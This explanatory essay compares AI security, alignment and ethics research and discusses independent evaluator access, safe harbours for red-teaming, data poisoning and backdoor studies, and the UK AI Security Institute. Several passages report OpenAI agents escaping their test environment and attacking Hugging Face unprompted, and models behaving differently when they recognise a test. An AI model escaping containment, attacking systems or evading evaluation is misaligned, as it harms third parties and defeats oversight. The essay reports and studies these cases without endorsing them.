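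The alignment question of how training led to the agents' behaviour remains largely unanswered. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to one week in July, although by its own account the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack. The investigators could therefore describe the behaviour much better than they could explain it. METR has since called for deeper studies of such incidents, according to The Decoder. Independent researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. They could also retrain a model without parts of that data to find out which parts had produced the behaviour.

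## Would a common framing help either side?

Security researchers can explain how OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, and alignment researchers are better placed to explain why the agents tried. The incident is therefore a good argument for a common framing, in which both fields would use the same terms and agree on whom they are protecting. They could agree on terms fairly easily, but agreeing on whom to protect would be much harder, at least for the Chicago lab.

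### How separate are the fields?

The closest thing to a measurement compares AI safety research with AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias and unfair treatment. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers published by 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers mainly about something else, leaving 6,442.

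Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if it matched only that field's keywords, and as mixed if it matched both. About a tenth were mixed. They classified authors the same way, using all of each author's papers.

They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same field. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors. It seems odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others, but all three fit this calculation to the first decimal place:

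$$\frac{S}{S+C}=0.735\qquad \frac{E}{E+C}=0.682\qquad \frac{S+E}{S+E+C}=0.831$$

Here S is the number of collaborations between two pure safety authors, E the number between two pure ethics authors, and C the number between one of each. Mixed authors are left out, although they make up 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in the network. The 83.1 percent therefore seems to describe only collaborations between specialists, although Roytburg and Miller present it as "over four out of every five collaborations". It's still a strong preference, since specialists who chose their partners at random would stay within their own field only about half the time.

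Their evidence that the two fields are connected mainly through a few people is weaker. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, but when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Ethics authors were also fairly distant from each other, with only 15 percent of pairs within five steps, compared with 16.9 percent of pairs with one author from each field.

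Security research is mostly missing from Roytburg and Miller's sample. Only one of the 12 conferences, SaTML, specialises in security, and it supplied 112 papers. The sample doesn't include the security conference where the Chicago lab presented Glaze. Roytburg and Miller also gave the language model a paper about making a system safe from "traditional cybersecurity threats" as an example of what to reject.

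The keywords listed in the study would split the three university groups' work between safety and ethics. Prompt injection counts as safety, while facial recognition, copyright and deepfakes count as ethics. Data poisoning and backdoors are on neither list. We therefore can't use the study to judge how far these groups are from alignment research, but it does show how badly they fit a division into safety and ethics.

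Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that there are many more than two camps, and list AI security professionals as one. People disagree about many separate questions, such as how capable AI will soon become and whether AI companies threaten democracy, and an answer to one doesn't settle the others. Zhao, for example, distrusts AI companies as much as many people who fear extinction do, but he has rated the companies' models far lower than they do. Bristow and her colleagues want more cooperation between camps, but their argument counts against a single framing for everyone.

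### What each side could gain

The poisoning studies show that the two fields already share methods. Roytburg and Miller propose that safety and ethics researchers should also share tests, such as one that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats different groups fairly. It would then be harder for a developer to improve safety at the expense of fairness, or the reverse, without anyone noticing.

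Security researchers could also contribute their experience with adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their methods to get round it. Ordinary tests rely on the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so alignment researchers increasingly have to treat the model as an adaptive attacker.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is about to conduct something close to a security audit at OpenAI, with the model itself as the possible threat. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

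Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer another reason to work together. They argue that safety depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A model could write the same email for an accountant and a fraudster, asking a colleague to open an attachment, and only the fraudster's would be dangerous. The recipient's spam filter may have a better chance of stopping the fraud than the model does. Eykholt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about defending the whole system.

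An alignment researcher could accept this for emails but object that it works less well for agents that act on their own for days. Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and they broke out of the system around them. For models like these, developers need both a stronger system and a better-behaved model, which is the best argument for a common framing.

### Why the Chicago lab might stay apart

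A common framing fails for Nightshade. Roytburg and Miller conclude that safety and ethics complement each other, partly because "a just system must be robust and controllable", but Nightshade would be useless against a model that was fully robust to poisoned data.

If Anthropic's researchers found an inexpensive way to neutralise poisoned training data, it would protect Claude's users from backdoors like those in the 250-document study. If the method also worked on images, it would help other companies train on the work of artists who object. The two fields could therefore differ on whether to welcome the method, even if they agreed on how it works.

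The Washington and Michigan groups have less to lose from a common framing, because they could adopt much of the alignment vocabulary without changing whom they protect. Isolating apps from each other protects users from malicious plugins and also helps the company that runs the platform. Carmakers and drivers both want cars that can read stop signs. Washington's work on surveillance and advertising would fit the vocabulary less well.

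Closer ties might also make researchers less critical. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. It also reports that some researchers may study milder attacks because they are unsure how companies will react. This evidence comes from informal discussions with colleagues, so it is a better guide to researchers' fears than to companies' behaviour.

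METR is a counterexample. Anthropic gave it non-public material to review the part of the company's February 2026 risk report on the dangers of automating AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the small sample and question framing in Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the nonprofit accepts no payment for this work, although companies have provided access and tokens (credit for using their models). Access therefore doesn't have to soften criticism, but one review by an unpaid evaluator is little evidence about evaluators whom the company pays.

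### Who may test a model?

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors, including Narayanan and Kapoor, proposed a "safe harbour" for independent researchers. The leading AI companies' terms of service banned many of the tests researchers use to find flaws, such as attempts to get past a model's refusals. The companies could suspend the accounts of researchers who broke these terms, or even sue them.

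OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and especially Midjourney were known to have suspended accounts. An artist who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem" repeatedly lost his account without warning and spent hundreds of dollars on new ones.

The proposal asks companies for two promises. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue anyone who tests a model in good faith and follows rules for reporting flaws. A company would treat such research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which would remove some of the uncertainty that Calo and colleagues found in that law. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. The technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, with an appeals process for mistaken suspensions.

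In return, researchers would leave other people's data alone, avoid disrupting the service, and keep flaws confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The promises would not protect anyone from criminal charges. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still ambiguous.

A safe harbour helps people who test a finished product from outside. By contrast, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.

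Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model designs. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

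OpenAI followed on 16 November with an agreement involving METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. It said it would share some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and discussions with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Critics said this fell short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,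 and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

| | Safe harbour | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can take part | Anyone who follows the rules | Six METR employees | Four organisations chosen by OpenAI |
| What they can examine | Released products | Most internal systems | Material for agreed topics |
| Who controls publication | The researcher, after a delay for fixes | METR, subject to narrow redactions | The assessors, with limits that vary by agreement |

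The arrangements depend on which evaluators the companies choose. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators should be independent of the developer and should not, for example, hold its shares or receive its funding. But Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already has a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

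Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He compared it unfavourably with the teams of resident examiners who inspect large banks. Krell sells security services, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute, since the six have to read Anthropic's documents and also design their own tests.

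The university groups would probably gain more from a safe harbour. Roesner and Kohno's team found the problems in ChatGPT's plugins by using the product as customers do, and a company might never have chosen them to look. Only someone inside OpenAI, though, could find out how training led its agents to attack Hugging Face.

Neither does much for artists. An evaluator who can search the training data could tell an illustrator whether a company had trained on her pictures, which Zhao says she can't prove from outside, but none of OpenAI's four assessments covers this. The safe harbour wouldn't protect an artist who posts Nightshade images, because she wants to disrupt the model rather than report a flaw.

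### Do limits on access protect the public?

Companies have good reason to limit access to their models, because some people who want to get past the safeguards intend harm. Companies also can't take a model back once they have released it for download. But a ban on all testing of safeguards will deter honest researchers more than criminals, who have less reason to respect a company's terms.

Some restrictions also protect companies from their critics. Midjourney changed its terms to threaten users with legal costs if they knowingly infringed copyright, which Longpre and colleagues see as a way to deter copyright research. Meta's licence for Llama 2, a model that anyone could download, ended a user's access if they used the model's outputs in an intellectual-property lawsuit. These rules could make it harder for an artist to gather evidence, and they would not stop anyone from building a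 weapon.

The worry that regulation favours large companies, which Bristow and colleagues also describe, applies to access to models too. If a government allowed only approved companies to release powerful models, the public might be safer from misuse but more dependent on those companies, and researchers would depend on them too. Much of the independent testing in 2024 used Llama models, partly because researchers could run them on their own computers without risking a suspended account.

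Openly released models let people mimic artists at home, but the Chicago lab also used them to develop and test its defences. Closed models might have spared some artists such mimicry, but they would have left the lab with less to work with and would not have stopped the companies that made them from scraping artists' work.

It matters who decides on access, and on what grounds. Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise not to block research merely because it might hurt their interests. They also suggest letting universities or other independent bodies approve researchers. Meta has tried something similar with data on its social-media users, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still choose only friendly partners. But a limit is easier to defend as protection for the public if someone other than the company can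 grant exceptions.

### What "security" means at the AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

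The announcement also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". When it opened in 2023, it aimed to explore all the risks, and eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* describes the change as a significant departure. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both accounts may be partly right, because the institute could continue most of its existing projects while ruling out subjects it might otherwise have taken up.

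The institute dropped some subjects but kept alignment. In a written statement ten days later, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's "security" therefore includes failures without a human attacker, which the NIST definition of adversarial machine learning leaves out. The government also said the institute would test both open and closed models, and later that year the institute worked with Anthropic on the 250-document study.

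The institute and the university groups share some concerns. The new team's work on AI-made images of child sexual abuse is close to the Washington lab's research on nudification, and Prakash or Mao could find much of the work on cyber-attacks familiar. But the British definition starts from threats to the nation and its citizens, mainly from criminals and hostile states, so it doesn't obviously cover a model that learns from an artist's work without permission.

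The government also treats some AI companies as partners. On the day of the name change, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. The institute can still criticise Anthropic's models, but it is unlikely to treat the company as the adversary the way Zhao and Zheng might.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objects to the new ties with the military. AI Now, an American research group, warns that advanced AI models have weaknesses that could endanger national security if armed forces adopt the models. This is a security argument in the Michigan sense, since it concerns what happens when someone attacks a system that other people rely on.

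Washington's researchers might object for a different reason. Their work on immigration surveillance treats the authorities as a possible threat, and the Home Office, the British institute's partner on crime, also runs the country's immigration system.
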